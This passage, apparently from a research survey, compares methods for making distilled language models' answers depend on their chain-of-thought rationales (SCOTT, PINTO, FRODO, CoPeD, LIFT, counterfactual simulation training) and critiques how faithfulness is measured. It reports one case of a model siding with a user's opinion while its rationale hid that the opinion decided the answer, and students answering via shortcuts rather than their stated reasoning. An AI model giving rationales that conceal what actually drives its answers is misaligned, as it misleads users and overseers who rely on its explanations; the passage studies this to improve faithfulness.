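The SCOTT row is probably a mistake. Its two scores exactly match those of Wang and colleagues' baseline trained on greedy rationales without the counterfactual loss, and neither SCOTT student has that pair of scores. The row is also blank for the two datasets that Wang and colleagues didn't use, as one would expect if Paul and colleagues had copied the numbers instead of training a student. Correcting the row wouldn't help SCOTT, whose two students scored 60.8% and 61.5% on StrategyQA and 63.0% and 63.5% on QASC.

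The comparison with ordinary distillation isn't fair to SCOTT in any case. Paul and colleagues used rationales from a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, while SCOTT's came from the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Their distillation baseline also trained one model to write rationales and another to answer, whereas a SCOTT student does both. Wang and colleagues held out part of the official training sets as new development sets, so the training data may have differed too.

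Plain fine-tuning doesn't involve a teacher, so comparing the SCOTT students with it is more informative. Plain fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate than the SCOTT students on StrategyQA and 4 to 5 points more accurate on QASC. But ordinary distillation from GPT-NeoX's greedy rationales was also less accurate than plain fine-tuning, by 1.6 and 2.8 points respectively. So a good part of the loss seems to come from learning GPT-NeoX's rationales at all, rather than from anything specific to SCOTT.

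*Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods using the same student, LLaMA2-7B, and the same teacher, ChatGPT. The students trained on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult tasks, including arithmetic and symbolic reasoning. On held-out questions from those tasks, SCOTT scored 42.4%, ordinary rationale distillation 54.2%, and fine-tuning on answers alone 51.5%. When four tests the students hadn't trained on were included in the average, SCOTT scored 30.8%, ordinary distillation 41.8%, and answer-only fine-tuning 48.2%.

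These losses are large, but they may not be due to SCOTT as its developers designed it. ChatGPT doesn't fully expose the token probabilities that contrastive decoding needs, and Dai and colleagues describe SCOTT only as adding counterfactual data, so they probably tested only the counterfactual half of the method. Their SCOTT student also scored 13.0% on AGIEval, a set of multiple-choice questions from human exams. Random guessing among four or five options would score higher, so the student may often have failed to give a valid answer.

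In a similar comparison, Xie and colleagues got an even worse result for SCOTT with a stronger student. Mistral-7B reached 72.5% on BIG-Bench Hard with ordinary distillation but 31.9% with SCOTT, 11 points below the weaker LLaMA2-7B trained with the same method. Since the stronger model scored lower, the result probably reflects a problem with the training setup or the answer format more than a general tendency of counterfactual pairs to reduce accuracy. Xie and colleagues took some of their numbers from Dai and colleagues, so the two comparisons aren't fully independent.

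Wang and colleagues' experiments remain the best evidence on how much the counterfactual loss reduces accuracy, because only they added it to the complete method while keeping everything else the same. They found almost no drop when a T5-3B student answered short commonsense questions. Still, the results for LLaMA2 and Mistral, together with the drop in accuracy that Hendriks and colleagues found in their smaller student, are enough reason to measure accuracy again before using the method with a different student or kind of task.

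### Has anyone else measured consistency?

Paul and colleagues also compared simulatability scores on StrategyQA, using the same formula as Wang and colleagues, and found that FRODO's were much higher than SCOTT's. In a separate test, they gave students rationales that GPT-4 had written for a different answer and measured how much the students' answers changed. That comes closer to testing whether answers depend on rationales, but they didn't include SCOTT in it.

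Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT and GPT-4 judge whether each student's rationale supported the student's own answer. On average, the two models found support in 74.2% of cases for ordinary distillation and 81.2% for Xie and colleagues' method. Xie and colleagues left SCOTT out of this test too, although SCOTT's main purpose is to improve consistency.

As of October 2026, no team without a competing method appears to have published a measurement of whether SCOTT's students follow their rationales more than other student models do.

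## What other ways of training on wrong or damaged rationales have been tried?

SCOTT's students train on complete arguments for wrong answers and learn to give those answers. Other researchers have filled the rationale with random words, inserted an irrelevant fact into it, or asked the student to correct a flawed one. The methods differ in what the student must output when given an altered rationale, which determines how heavily training penalizes the student for ignoring it.

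### Less confidence when the rationale is damaged

In *PINTO*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained a small model to be less sure of its answer when they damaged its rationale. This was gentler than the approach in SCOTT, which Peifeng Wang led a year later.

PINTO uses two models. GPT-NeoX, which later became SCOTT's teacher, writes the rationales, and its parameters are frozen during training. Given a prompt with seven worked examples, it writes a rationale for every answer option without being told which one is right. For the strawberry question, it would write one rationale for "yes" and one for "no". If it wrote only one rationale per question, that rationale would in effect determine the answer, and the second model would only have to copy it. Wang, Chan and colleagues also assumed that it is hard for a model to recall accurate facts that support a wrong option.

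The second model, the reasoner, is a T5-base with 220 million parameters. It reads the question, the list of options *A* and the rationale $r_i$ for one option $a_i$. The option's score is the average log probability of its tokens:

$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{|a_i|}\sum_{j} \log P(a_{i,j} \mid a_{i,<j}, q, A, r_i).$$

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the reasoner picks the most probable option.

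The reasoner trains on each question with intact rationales and with damaged ones. For half of the training batches, on average, the damage consists of hiding the rationale completely. For the rest, random tokens from the vocabulary replace 30% of the rationale's tokens. With intact rationales, the target is a probability of 1 for the right option. With damaged ones, it is

$$Q' = (1-\varepsilon)\,Q + \varepsilon\,U,$$

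where *Q* is the ordinary target, *U* spreads the probability evenly over all the options, and ε is a setting between 0 and 1. This is called label smoothing. If ε is 0.2 and there are five options, the right one gets a target of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, and each of the others gets 0.04.

The right answer is still the most probable one in the smoothed target, so PINTO's reasoner learns only to lower its confidence when the rationale is damaged, never to change its answer. With these numbers, a reasoner that ignores the rationale does best by giving the right option a probability of 0.92 in both cases, for an average loss of 0.39. A reasoner that detects damage can reach 0.33. Ignoring the rationale therefore adds only 0.06 to the loss, compared with 1.39 for SCOTT's pairs on five options if one leaves out the tags. A larger ε would increase this difference, but a reasoner could still get the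 full reduction in loss by detecting random words, without following any argument.

For each way of training the reasoner, the table shows accuracy followed by the LAS score, both averaged over four runs. OpenBookQA is a set of four-option science questions.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 58.68 / – | 58.12 / – | 55.85 / – | 35.58 / – |
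| Intact rationales only | 59.48 / 18.75 | 57.11 / 1.50 | 56.65 / 17.03 | 37.50 / 37.91 |
| Question sometimes hidden | 59.64 / 20.40 | 51.45 / 0.62 | 57.55 / 18.76 | 35.37 / 37.54 |
| Rationale sometimes hidden | 60.46 / 17.44 | 59.12 / 1.74 | 58.35 / 13.06 | 37.39 / 34.06 |
| Random tokens | 60.38 / 22.54 | 58.72 / 2.11 | 58.10 / 18.01 | 37.47 / 34.61 |
| Both kinds of damage (PINTO) | 61.67 / 24.22 | 60.87 / 3.35 | 58.85 / 18.02 | 37.82 / 38.98 |

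PINTO has the highest accuracy on every dataset, though its lead on QASC is only 0.3 points. It also has the highest LAS on every dataset except OpenBookQA. In five further tests, the reasoner trained on one dataset and answered questions from another, and PINTO did better than training on intact rationales in all five, by 0.3 to 3.9 points.

The results for each kind of damage alone are less encouraging. Hiding the rationale lowered LAS on three of the four datasets compared with training on intact rationales. This makes sense, because the reasoner then practises finding the right answer from the question alone. Random tokens gave higher LAS than hiding the rationale on every dataset. Wang, Chan and colleagues write that random tokens were also better for accuracy, but hiding the rationale was slightly more accurate on three datasets.

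The PINTO paper's LAS scores may not include the adjustment for leakage. Its scores for GPT-NeoX answering on its own match the SCOTT paper's on the three datasets the papers share, and the SCOTT paper defines its score as the raw gain.

Wang, Chan and colleagues also tested the reasoner with irrelevant rationales. They paired each test question's options with a random question, had GPT-NeoX write a rationale for the pair, and gave it to the reasoner with the original question. PINTO lost 2.62 points of accuracy on CommonsenseQA and 1.55 on OpenBookQA, while a reasoner trained on intact rationales lost 0.88 and 0.35. They take the larger drops as evidence of greater faithfulness. But PINTO still scored about 59.1% on CommonsenseQA, slightly more than the model trained without rationales, so it apparently relies mostly on the question and only modestly on the rationale. The test could also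 miss part of the effect, since a reasoner that becomes less confident but keeps its answer loses no accuracy.

PINTO also takes a lot of compute to use, because GPT-NeoX has to write a rationale for every answer option of every new question. The small model therefore doesn't replace the large one, as a distilled student would.

### A different answer for a different rationale

Paul and colleagues went back to asking for a different answer. Their method, FRODO, trains two small models, one to write the rationale and one to reason from it to an answer, so neither needs the large model after training.

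The writer learns from pairs. For each question, GPT-3 supplies a correct rationale $r$ and a bad one $r'$, which either leads to a different answer or consists of irrelevant facts. After ordinary fine-tuning, the writer trains with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(f(r) - f(r')\big), \qquad f(r) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(r \mid q)}.$$

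Here $\pi_{\text{sft}}$ is the writer after fine-tuning, $\pi_\theta$ is the writer during DPO, β is a scaling factor, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the correct rationale becomes more probable, relative to the bad one, than it was before DPO. This trains the writer to avoid wrong rationales, whereas SCOTT's student reads them but is not trained to write or avoid them.

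DPO seems to have little effect on the rationales. In a manual check of 100 rationales, the share judged relevant rose from 74% to 77% on QuaRel, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics, and from 54% to 59% on OpenBookQA. These changes are too small to distinguish from chance in samples of this size.

*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) also trains a model away from bad rationales, in mathematics. It generates them by showing a model the answer, which encourages the model to jump to that answer without justification. SCOTT also shows its teacher the answer, but trains the student to imitate the resulting rationales.

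FRODO's second model, the reasoner, has three losses, which developers add together with adjustable weights. Two of them concern the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\log P(a^* \mid q, r), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}} = -\log P(a' \mid q, r').$$

The first loss trains the reasoner to give the right answer after a correct rationale, and the second trains it to give the wrong answer after a rationale that supports that answer. The second is SCOTT's counterfactual loss, and Paul and colleagues cite SCOTT when they introduce it. Their reasoner receives only the question and the rationale, with no tag marking which examples are counterfactual. So if the two losses are weighted equally, the lower limit of ln 2 on the loss of a student that ignores its rationale also applies here.

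The student model could still answer without reading the argument. The correct rationales came from an earlier project, while Paul and colleagues generated the counterfactual ones with their own prompts. If the two sets differ in style, the student could use the style as a hidden tag and flip its answers to yes/no questions in the same way.

The third loss compares the score *h* that the reasoner gives the right answer under the two rationales. Paul and colleagues print it as

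$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \max(0,\; t \cdot \text{IE} + m), \qquad \text{IE} = h(q, r, a^*) - h(q, r', a^*),$$

with *t* = 1 and *m* = 1. They want the right answer to score higher after the correct rationale, so IE should be large. But the printed loss grows with IE, so minimising it would do the opposite. If the right answer scores 3.0 after the correct rationale and 1.0 after the wrong one, IE is 2 and the printed loss is 3. The usual form of this loss has a minus sign, max(0, *m* − IE), which gives 0 here, as intended. The results suggest that the code uses the usual form, but anyone who implements FRODO from the paper should correct the sign.

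To test whether the reasoner follows its rationale, Paul and colleagues had GPT-4 alter each question and write a rationale for the altered version. For example, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became a question about Neptune, who is a sea god like Poseidon. The reasoner then answered the original question with each rationale. The controlled indirect effect is its accuracy with the original rationale minus its accuracy with the new one, which would be zero for a reasoner that ignored the rationale.

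| Training of T5-3B | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Ordinary rationale distillation | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |
| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| FRODO without the margin-ranking loss | 36.2 | 30.6 |

On StrategyQA, the counterfactual loss contributes more than the margin-ranking loss. Without the counterfactual loss, FRODO's lead over ordinary distillation falls from 7.7 points to 2.4. On QuaRel, the whole method adds 2.0 points. The table gives only differences between two accuracies, so part of a gain could come from using good rationales better rather than following wrong ones more often. Paul and colleagues also noticed that rationales for multiple-choice questions often contain the answer and that ordinary students learn to copy it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) attributes much of other models' sensitivity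 to corrupted reasoning to the same kind of copying.

FRODO's counterfactual loss seems to improve accuracy, whereas SCOTT's slightly reduced it on average. Removing the loss from FRODO lowered the accuracy of students with 770 million parameters by an average of 3.1 points across four datasets. Paul and colleagues trained a separate reasoner, used no tags, and had rationales from a much stronger teacher. Any of these could explain the difference.

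With T5-3B models, FRODO reached 82.1% accuracy on StrategyQA, 17 points above ordinary distillation and 12 above the GPT-3.5 model that generated the rationales. With the other three model sizes or families tested, its lead over ordinary distillation on this dataset was between 2.1 and 4.8 points. I would treat these smaller leads as the better guide to what the method adds.

### Correcting a wrong rationale

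Xie and colleagues proposed CoPeD (Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation), which trains a student to correct a wrong rationale instead of following it.

ChatGPT, the teacher, writes a correct and an incorrect rationale for each question, with similar steps but different conclusions. Xie and colleagues took their prompts from *Beyond Imitation* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2024). *Beyond Imitation* estimates that about 4.7% of the steps in a rationale affect its conclusion. Pairing rationales that differ in little besides those steps should help the student find them. Xie and colleagues count a rationale as correct if it ends in the gold answer.

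The student then has two tasks. In the first, it reads the question and writes the correct rationale, the words "the rationale is right", and the answer. In the second, it reads the question, the erroneous rationale and the words "the rationale is wrong", and writes the correct rationale. For the strawberry question, it might have to turn a passage about gentle exercise into one about stooping. The two losses have equal weight.

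This may teach the student to write better rationales, but gives it little reason to follow them. Each question still has a single answer in the training data, so the student can learn to answer from the question alone. The correction task ends with a rationale and includes no answer. Xie and colleagues argue that the two tasks cut the link between question and answer, but the losses don't penalise a student for using that link.

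A second part of CoPeD deals with rationales that end in the gold answer without supporting it. It gives each training example *i* a weight

$$w_i = \text{softmax}_i\left(-\frac{L_r + L_a + |L_r - L_a|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $L_r$ is the student's loss on the rationale, $L_a$ is its loss on the answer, and the temperature τ controls how much the weights can differ. The numerator is just twice the larger of the two losses. Suppose one example has losses of 1.0 and 0.1 and another has losses of 1.0 and 3.0. At τ = 5, the best setting Xie and colleagues found, their relative weights are 0.69 and 0.31. The student learns less from the second example, where the rationale apparently didn't help it predict the answer.

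However, a low answer loss can also come from a shortcut. If the student already associates ailments and chores with "no", it will predict "no" when given the rationale that the back is not a fruit. That example would then have a low answer loss and a high weight, even though the weighting should filter out its rationale.

In the main comparison, with LLaMA2-7B as the student, CoPeD reached 69.8% accuracy on held-out BIG-Bench Hard questions, compared with 58.5% for ordinary distillation. The correction task alone gave 63.1% and the weighting alone 60.9%. With Mistral-7B, the full method added only 2.7 points.

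Besides asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether each rationale supported the student's own answer, Xie and colleagues asked whether it supported the gold answer, which they call soundness. Each judge's share of "yes" answers, in percent, was:

| Source of rationales | Supports own answer (ChatGPT) | Supports own answer (GPT-4) | Supports gold answer (ChatGPT) | Supports gold answer (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
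| Teacher | 86.6 | 86.9 | 74.8 | 71.5 |
| Ordinary distillation | 80.5 | 67.9 | 64.0 | 54.5 |
| CoPeD | 83.8 | 78.5 | 72.6 | 67.9 |

CoPeD scored higher with both judges. Support for the student's own answer rose by 3.3 points with ChatGPT as the judge and by 10.6 with GPT-4. Averaged over the judges, support for the gold answer rose by 10.9 points, almost exactly as much as accuracy did. This would be expected if the student's rationales mostly support its own answers and more of those answers are now right. The test used unedited rationales, so the first two columns measure whether the rationales are consistent with the answers, not whether the answers depend on them.

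Xie and colleagues also hoped that the student would check its own rationales in use and correct the bad ones, but they report that it struggles to recognise its mistakes. This may be partly because the student is often trained to write "the rationale is right", while "the rationale is wrong" appears only in its input.

### Carrying on from a damaged step

*LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) alters a single step of the rationale and lets the model continue from there. The model trains on its own rationales, so LIFT has no teacher.

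The model first answers a question *q* with a rationale *r* and an answer *a*. Swaroop and colleagues then replace one step with an irrelevant fact from a related field, which the model rewrites in the style of the original step. For the strawberry question, a sentence about stooping might become one about how many bones the spine has. The model writes the rest of the rationale again, producing an altered version $r^{(i)}$, and the step's score is

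$$s_i = \log P(a \mid q, r) - \log P(a \mid q, r^{(i)}).$$

A score of 0.7 means the original answer has become about half as likely. Swaroop and colleagues discard altered rationales that score below 0.5, because the model has usually ignored the change or recovered from it, and those that score above 8, because they are usually incoherent. They fine-tune the model on the rest, giving more weight to higher scores. The loss is computed only on the text after the inserted fact, so the model learns to let such a fact affect what it writes next without learning to write irrelevant facts itself.

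To protect accuracy, Swaroop and colleagues add the gold answer to the end of the highest-scoring altered rationales, which works against this aim. These rationales had moved furthest from the model's original answer, so whenever that answer was correct, the model is trained to give it after reasoning that points away from it.

On StrategyQA, they compared LIFT with the same models fine-tuned on final answers only. The last three columns give the average drop in the answer's log probability after three kinds of damage:

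| Model | Accuracy (%) | Step replaced, rest rewritten | Step replaced, rest kept | Step and rest removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77 → 84 | 0.07 → 0.72 | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.21 → 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87 → 91 | 0.09 → 0.45 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.15 → 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87 → 86 | 0.03 → 0.58 | 0.05 → 0.12 | 0.15 → 0.48 |

The scores rise in every case, including the last column, which matters most because it involves no inserted facts and the models had not trained on that kind of damage. The effects are still moderate. Removing a step and everything after it from Qwen3-8B's rationale makes its answer only about 1.4 times less likely, so the model can often reach the answer without much of the rationale.

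LIFT probably looks better than it is because it is compared with fine-tuning on answers alone, which may itself teach a model to rely less on its rationale. A fairer baseline would be training on the same model's unaltered rationales. LIFT can also reduce accuracy. Mistral-7B drops from 50% to 41% on grade-school mathematics, and the error margins don't overlap, although Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change.

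### Changing the question instead of the rationale

In other work on distillation, "counterfactual" refers to a change in the question. Feng and colleagues introduced one such method, counterfactual distillation, in 2024. According to Xie and colleagues, its main result was that small models reasoned better and were more robust to kinds of data they had not trained on. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Language Models via Counterfactual Explanations* also uses altered questions, specifically ones that flip the teacher's prediction, and is meant for cases with few training examples.

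An altered strawberry question might ask whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries from waist-high tables, with "yes" as the answer. A student that answers "no" whenever a question pairs an ailment with a chore would get this wrong, so training on it discourages that shortcut. But each question still has only one answer, so a student could learn a more detailed shortcut that accounts for the tables without using its rationale.

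*COFFEQA* keeps the question but alters the accompanying passage so that it leads to a different answer. A student then can't succeed from the question alone. But the student learns to follow a text it is given, and this may not carry over to a rationale it has written itself.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) also alters questions, but does so to train rationales that reveal what the answers depend on. Its training signal comes from a simulator's predictions, which LAS uses only for measurement. SCOTT instead changes the student's answers so that they follow from its rationales.

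In the main version, a prompt contains a cue, such as the user's opinion about the answer. The model writes a rationale and an answer, and also answers the same question without the cue. A simulator reads the rationale and the first answer, then predicts the second answer. If the model switched to "no" because the user favoured "no", a good rationale would mention this, and the simulator could then predict "yes" for the version without the cue.

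When the simulator fails, the model rewrites its rationale, up to ten times, until the simulator's prediction is right. Training then makes the successful rationales more likely and the failed ones less likely. In one example, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had agreed with a user that eating a husband's last doughnut was no big deal, without saying in its rationale that the user's opinion decided the answer. After training, it gave the same answer, but it explained in its rationale why the act seemed wrong and then said it would adjust its response to fit the user's view.

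Hase and Potts measured success with a score that combines how often the simulator detects a cue's influence with how rarely it reports influence when there was none. Their main result is a 35-point improvement in this score, with a drop of one or two points in the model's accuracy. For ordinary variations on a question, without cues, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, a simulator given only the answers improved as well, so even that gain came from more predictable answers rather than better rationales.

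The effect of training also depended on the kind of cue. When Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B with cues in favor of an option, the score rose from 34% to 72%. With cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts trained large models on rationales the models had written themselves. Smaller models in the same family gained less, so a distilled student might also benefit less.

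The table lists what each method changes, what the model then has to do, and how its developers tested the result:

| Method | What changes | What the model has to do | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOTT | The whole rationale, to support a wrong answer | Give the wrong answer, under a tag | Simulator; random tokens; substituted rationales |
| PINTO | The rationale, by hiding it or replacing 30% of its tokens | Keep the right answer with less confidence | Simulator; irrelevant rationales |
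| FRODO | The whole rationale, to support a wrong answer | Reasoner: give the wrong answer. Writer: avoid such rationales | Simulator; rationales for altered questions |
| CoPeD | The whole rationale, to reach a wrong conclusion | Write the correct rationale | Judgments by ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| LIFT | One step, to an irrelevant fact | Continue from the altered step | Drop in the answer's probability after steps change or disappear |
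| Counterfactual distillation | The question | Answer the altered question | Performance on familiar and unfamiliar data |
| Counterfactual Simulation Training | The question, or a cue beside it | Write a rationale that predicts its answer to the other version | Simulator, on new questions and cues |

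## Do high scores or sensitivity to edits prove that the answer depends on the rationale?

A simulatability score measures how well a student's rationales predict its answers. It can't show that an answer depends on its rationale, because the question can produce both. Suppose the words "back pain" and "picking" lead a student to write about stooping, and separately lead it to answer "no". The rationale then predicts the answer well without affecting it. In a causal graph of this student, arrows run from the question to the rationale and to the answer, but dependence requires an arrow from the rationale to the answer.

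To find out whether the answer depends on the rationale, one has to change the rationale and see whether the answer changes. Such edits are much better evidence than high scores, but an answer can also change because the edited text is garbled or because the student copies the rationale's last sentence.

### Two students with identical outputs

Suppose two students always choose the most probable token, so each gives one rationale and one answer per question. Both write the same rationale $r(q)$ for every question $q$. One student, the reader, computes its answer $f(r(q))$ from the rationale, while the other, the blind student, computes its answer $g(q)$ from the question alone. Their answers agree on every question.

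Raw simulatability gain and LAS use only questions, rationales and answers, which are the same for both students, so both get the same scores. Predicting their answers to other questions doesn't distinguish them, because they agree on those as well. Distinguishing them requires pairing a question with a rationale that neither student would write for it, such as the strawberry question with a rationale about gentle exercise. Given that pair, the reader answers "yes", while the blind student still answers "no".

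Real students won't match this perfectly, but distillation makes near matches likely. The better the teacher's rationales support the gold answers, the more often a student that learned the two separately will produce a rationale and an answer that agree. Contrastive decoding could therefore raise a student's score without making its answers depend on its rationales.

The same ambiguity applies to individual steps within a rationale. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) contrasts two idealised cases. In one, the computation behind a step shapes the later reasoning and, through it, the answer. In the other, the model still writes the step, but information it already had drives the later reasoning and the answer. The text can look the same in both cases, so the method estimates a step's importance by intervening on the computation behind it and measuring the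 change in the model's confidence.

A simulatability score also depends on how strong the simulator is. If a student always gives the same answer to the same question, a perfect simulator could predict that answer from the question alone. The gain from adding the rationale would then be zero, both for a student that reads its rationale and for one that ignores it. So a low score doesn't rule out dependence either. A developer who replaced an old T5 simulator with a strong modern model might see the scores fall even though the student hadn't changed.

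*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) introduces a normalised version of the gain that is meant to stay informative as models improve. A predictor reads a model's explanation and forecasts the model's answer to a related question. Explanations helped for every model tested, and the paper argues that they reveal information about the model that an outside observer can't get. This helps anyone who wants to anticipate the model's behaviour, but the blind student's rationales would help the predictor exactly as much as the reader's. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) more modestly treats simulatability as a measure of how useful explanations are to people, which seems the better way to read such scores.

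### Scores for rationales written after the answer

One can check how high a score gets without any dependence by testing a student that answers first. For the PINTO paper, Wang, Chan and colleagues trained two T5-base students on the same GPT-NeoX rationales, one to write the rationale first and the other to answer first. These are their LAS scores, although, as with PINTO's other scores, they may not include the adjustment for leakage:

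| Dataset | Rationale first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 11.30 | 6.86 |
| StrategyQA | 1.29 | −2.68 |
| OpenBookQA | 13.76 | 12.30 |
| QASC | 31.82 | 18.48 |

The answer-first student writes its rationales after its answers, so the rationales can't have influenced the answers. It still gets 89% of the rationale-first student's score on OpenBookQA and 58% on QASC. Its rationales help the simulator because the student can write them to support the answer it has already given. GPT-3, prompted to write its rationale first, scored 1.38 on CommonsenseQA, well below the answer-first student.

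The rationale-first student scores higher than the answer-first student on all four datasets, and part of its lead may come from the rationale affecting the answer. However, it was also less accurate on all four, and if its mistakes made its answers harder to predict from the question, the rationale could improve the simulator's predictions by more. SCOTT's largest improvement over ordinary distillation was 10.0 points. On two datasets, the simulator gained more than that from the answer-first student's rationales, which had no influence on that student's answers.

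Hase and colleagues had already run a similar comparison in 2020, with human-written rationales as a reference. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

| How the model produces its rationale | Can the rationale affect the answer? | LAS on SNLI | LAS on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a separate task, without seeing its answer | no | −15.83 (±1.81) | −7.07 (±3.59) |
| As a separate task, after seeing its answer | no | 4.34 (±4.12) | −1.31 (±4.04) |
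| Before the answer, for a second model to read | yes | 0.55 (±0.87) | 3.76 (±1.83) |
| One for each option, for a second model to read | yes | 6.74 (±4.53) | 10.32 (±3.39) |
| Human-written | – | 4.31 (±1.97) | 14.73 (±3.84) |

On SNLI, the model that explained its answer afterwards scored 4.34, almost the same as the human rationales. The match could be a coincidence, because the interval runs from about 0.2 to 8.5, and the same design scored 16 points below the human rationales on CommonsenseQA.

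In both separate-task designs, the rationale cannot affect the answer. The designs differ only in whether the model sees its answer before explaining it. Seeing the answer raised LAS by 20 points on SNLI and by almost 6 on CommonsenseQA. The SNLI gap may be nearer 10 points, since the lower-scoring design got about −5 with two other random seeds. So LAS can rise when the rationale draws on the answer, even if the answer does not depend on the rationale.

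Hase and colleagues' adjustment for leakage doesn't address this problem because their causal diagram leaves out the causes of the student's own answer. The diagram shows what leads the simulator to a correct prediction: the question, the content of the rationale, and any direct statement of the answer.

### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, separates the influence that the question has on the answer through the rationale from the influence it has by any other route. Paul and colleagues applied it to twelve language models before they developed FRODO. They took an original question $q_0$ with its rationale $r_0$, and an altered question $q_1$ with its rationale $r_1$, and then mixed them:

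$$\text{indirect effect} = \text{Acc}(q_0, r_0) - \text{Acc}(q_0, r_1),$$

$$\text{direct effect} = \text{Acc}(q_0, r_0) - \text{Acc}(q_1, r_0).$$

These differences measure direct and indirect effects only if accuracy means agreement with the answer to the original question. Suppose $q_1$ is the strawberry question with waist-high tables, and $r_1$ is the rationale that nobody has to stoop. The blind student answers "no" to the original question even when it is followed by $r_1$, so the indirect effect is zero. It answers "yes" to the altered question even when it is followed by the rationale about stooping, so the direct effect is large. For the reader, the indirect effect is large and the direct effect is zero.

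Paul and colleagues call the effects natural when the model under study wrote the rationales and controlled when GPT-4 wrote them. Here are some of their results, in percentage points, for StrategyQA and for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems:

| Model | Author of the rationales | StrategyQA, indirect | StrategyQA, direct | GSM8K, indirect | GSM8K, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
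| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 40.0 | 22.2 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 15.3 | 9.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 57.8 | 16.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | GPT-4 | 24.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 8.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | GPT-4 | 8.4 | 30.5 | 1.4 | 36.7 |
| Flan-T5-11B | GPT-4 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 31.2 | 12.2 |

These models are now several generations old, so their exact scores matter less than how much the effects varied with training and task. Flan-T5, trained on chains of thought, had the largest controlled indirect effect on StrategyQA. The chat version of LLaMA-2-7B, trained on human feedback, had much smaller indirect effects than the base version. Paul and colleagues suggest that training on chains of thought may make models rely on them more, and that training on human feedback may do the opposite. The finished models they compared also differed in other ways, so this explanation is still a guess,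 though a plausible one.

The indirect effect can also be small when the model has taken the rationale into account. On mathematics problems, GPT-4 often treated the altered steps as mistakes and wrote correct ones. It had evidently read the rationale, but its answer stayed the same. In the Poseidon example, a careful reader could accept the whole rationale about Neptune and still answer "no" about Vulcan.

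Difficulty also matters, because accuracy can't fall by more than its starting value. For LLaMA-3-70B, the indirect effect on mathematics dropped from 66.9 points on problems with two reasoning steps to 37.5 on problems with six. Paul and colleagues conclude that longer rationales are less faithful. But if the model solves fewer of the longer problems to begin with, there are fewer correct answers that a wrong rationale could make incorrect.

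The best-known figure from the analysis is that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when it received an altered rationale. This figure equals GPT-4's average indirect effect, measured as a drop in accuracy, across the three tasks tested, so it may not be a count of changed answers.

### What different edits can show

Removing a rationale and contradicting it test different things. If the student gives the same answer without the rationale, it didn't need the rationale. If its answer changes to match a wrong rationale, the rationale can override whatever the student would have answered from the question. A student may be able to reach "no" from either the question or its rationale, so removing the rationale changes nothing, even though a rationale for "yes" might change the answer.

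*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested two kinds of edit to the rationales for 50 correct answers per pairing of model and dataset. One replaced the rationale with an ellipsis, and the other added a mistake that implied the opposite answer. If a model can answer either from the question alone or from the rationale, the added mistake should change more answers than the ellipsis. A single percentage for "reliance on the rationale" would hide any such difference.

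Wang and colleagues damaged the rationales of SCOTT's students with random tokens. This removes information and can add misleading words, but it also puts the decoder in a state that never occurred in training. The large drop in the students' accuracy therefore shows that their answers depend on the decoder's text, but not that they depend on the arguments in it.

How much a rationale affects the answer can also depend on who wrote it. ChatGPT's indirect effect on StrategyQA was 15.3 points with its own rationales but only 2.6 with GPT-4's, although on mathematics the source made almost no difference. A student might likewise ignore or overreact to a passage in an unfamiliar style. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) includes an edit that could serve as a control, in which another model writes a correct next step in the first person. If the answer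 changes after that step, wrong content can't be the cause.

Comparing rationales that the student samples at random would avoid using text the student didn't write. This follows from how language models generate text, not from a published experiment on students. A student that samples its tokens will write different rationales for the same question on different runs. Only chance determines which rationale it writes, so if some rationales are followed by "no" more often than others, the difference must come from the text. A developer could sample a hundred rationales for the strawberry question, have another model sort them by the answer their reasons support, and compare the probability of "no" in each group. The method fails when a student always argues for the same answer. It also can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the conclusion, since a rationale that argues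 for "yes" will usually end with "yes".

Edit tests can also favour a student trained on similar edits. FRODO's reasoner learned to give a different answer after a counterfactual rationale, and Paul and colleagues then tested it with counterfactual rationales. Its higher score is evidence that its answers depend on that kind of text, but does not show whether they also depend on the rationales it reads in ordinary use, whose mistakes are smaller and less obvious. Wang and colleagues' test with random tokens does not favour SCOTT's students in this way, because they had never trained on random tokens.

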